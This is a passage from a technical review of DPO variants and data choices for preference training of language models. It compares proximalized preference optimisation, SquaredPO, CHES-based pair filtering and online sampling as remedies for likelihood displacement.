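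Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start from a different reading of the DPO loss. Averaged over all possible pairs, it has the same gradient as

−β × average of s(y) log π_θ(y) + ½ × average of KL(½ ‖ σ(difference in implicit rewards))

The score s(y) is a response's average win rate minus one half. The second part is a regulariser that penalises any difference in implicit reward between two responses. If it covers every possible response, it is zero only when the policy equals the reference policy. In practice, DPO computes it only on the pairs in the dataset, so it does not penalise an equal fall in the implicit rewards of those responses. The first part does not penalise such a fall either, because the scores average to zero.

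Guo and colleagues restore the missing part without generating any text. They combine all the responses outside the data into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the responses in the data. For preference pairs, one version of their method amounts to DPO with extra records in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. A coefficient η sets the weight of these ties.

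For long responses, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 under both models, so its implicit reward is practically zero. A tie then pulls the labelled response back towards its reference probability. For a single pair and η = 2/3, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

DPO loss − ½ log[σ(βu_c) σ(−βu_c)] − ½ log[σ(βu_r) σ(−βu_r)]

The table shows that both responses in the falling pair recover at about the same rate. If their log-probabilities can change independently, training on the pair ends with the chosen response's log-probability about 7.6 units above its reference value and the rejected response's about 7.6 below. This corrects an error of 10 but not one of 20. Setting η closer to 1 weakens the ties and allows larger corrections, but gives less protection.

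Guo and colleagues report that the method raised the probability of preferred responses. Mistral-7B trained with it on UltraFeedback scored 29.0% on IFEval, against 19.2% with DPO, and had a length-controlled win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.4%. DPO was slightly ahead in raw win rate and on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. Each figure is the best over a range of β values. The method has an additional coefficient to tune, and the wrong value can greatly reduce performance. In an extreme test that used simple good-or-bad labels and discarded 99% of the good responses, increasing this coefficient from 2.5 to 17.5 raised the win rate from 5.6% to 57.2%.

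### Changing the divergence

SquaredPO replaces the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. Pipano and colleagues consider penalties that apply a function f to the ratio t between a response's probability under the policy and under the reference policy. For KL, f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e. As explained earlier, if the penalty covers only the responses in the data, its optimum can push them down to that ratio or lower. Pipano and colleagues therefore look for functions whose lowest point is at t = 1 or above. They choose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which gives

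loss = −log σ( β [ u_c exp(−u_c) − u_r exp(−u_r) ] )

They describe the loss as DPO with an adaptive β, because the factor exp(−u) grows when a response loses probability. If the chosen response had fallen by 5 units and the rejected one by 4, the push on the chosen response at β = 0.1 would be 89, about 1,700 times as strong as under DPO.

For the falling pair, where the rejected response has fallen further, the term for u_r = −11 is so large that the loss is effectively zero and the pair has no influence on the next update. Even at β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a fall of 5 units in the rejected response alone reduces the gradient weight from 0.5 to about 0.0006. Because u exp(−u) peaks at u = 1, the loss also pushes the chosen response back down once it is more than e times as probable as under the reference policy. SquaredPO thus keeps both responses within a few units of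 where they started, and a pair's own gradient can hardly correct an error of 10 units.

When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but they lost less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The table gives each method's win rate against the model before training.

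| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoids the damage that longer training does under DPO, but its win rate never gets far above 50%. A policy that barely changed during training would produce similar figures. The experiments used standard DPO settings, so tuning might improve SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues note that their condition on f is necessary to prevent displacement but not proven sufficient.

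### Choosing different pairs

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues is the most direct comparison between changing the loss and changing the data. Plain DPO on the models' own responses lowered refusal rates. Refusal rates did not fall when the models were trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, or on "gold" pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer from other models. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen refusals was less effective at preventing the drop than filtering by CHES score.

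A supervised loss acts on one refusal, whereas removing pairs in which both responses are refusals stops training from lowering the probability of an acceptable answer. This may explain why filtering worked better.

Filtering at this level discards 19 out of 20 pairs. In other tasks, the discarded pairs may be the informative ones, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in a single wrong step. A loss that keeps the chosen response probable may be a better choice for those tasks. Filtering by CHES score also does not select pairs by their reference margins, so the remaining pairs can still be ranked in the wrong order.

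Collecting gold pairs requires outside responses and reliable labels. Generating pairs with the policy itself is easier to automate and should also help. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, and the regulariser in the decomposition by Guo and colleagues has no gradient. A DPO step then changes the policy in proportion to s(y), each response's average win rate minus one half. If the current policy generated the responses, moving in this direction increases its expected win rate against its own earlier answers. GRPO has the same safeguard, which weakens with large steps and few samples.

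A fixed dataset provides much less of this protection. It becomes outdated as soon as the policy changes, and one pair per prompt gives a noisy estimate of each response's win rate. Sampling from the policy once, before training, is not enough to prevent displacement. Displacement occurred in both the refusal experiment and the GSM8K experiment by Pang, Yuan and colleagues, even though the models had generated their own pairs.

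Sampling new responses throughout training should come closer to the theoretical case. Fisch and colleagues cite several studies in which these online methods outperformed training on fixed pairs, especially when good responses were improbable under the starting policy. Those studies compared the quality of the final models and did not isolate displacement as the reason for the difference. Guo and colleagues estimate that generating responses is 10 to 100 times slower than training, and every new response must also be judged.

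A model often favours the rejected response even in pairs built from its own answers, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct did. Developers who sample fresh pairs therefore still have to check the absolute margins.
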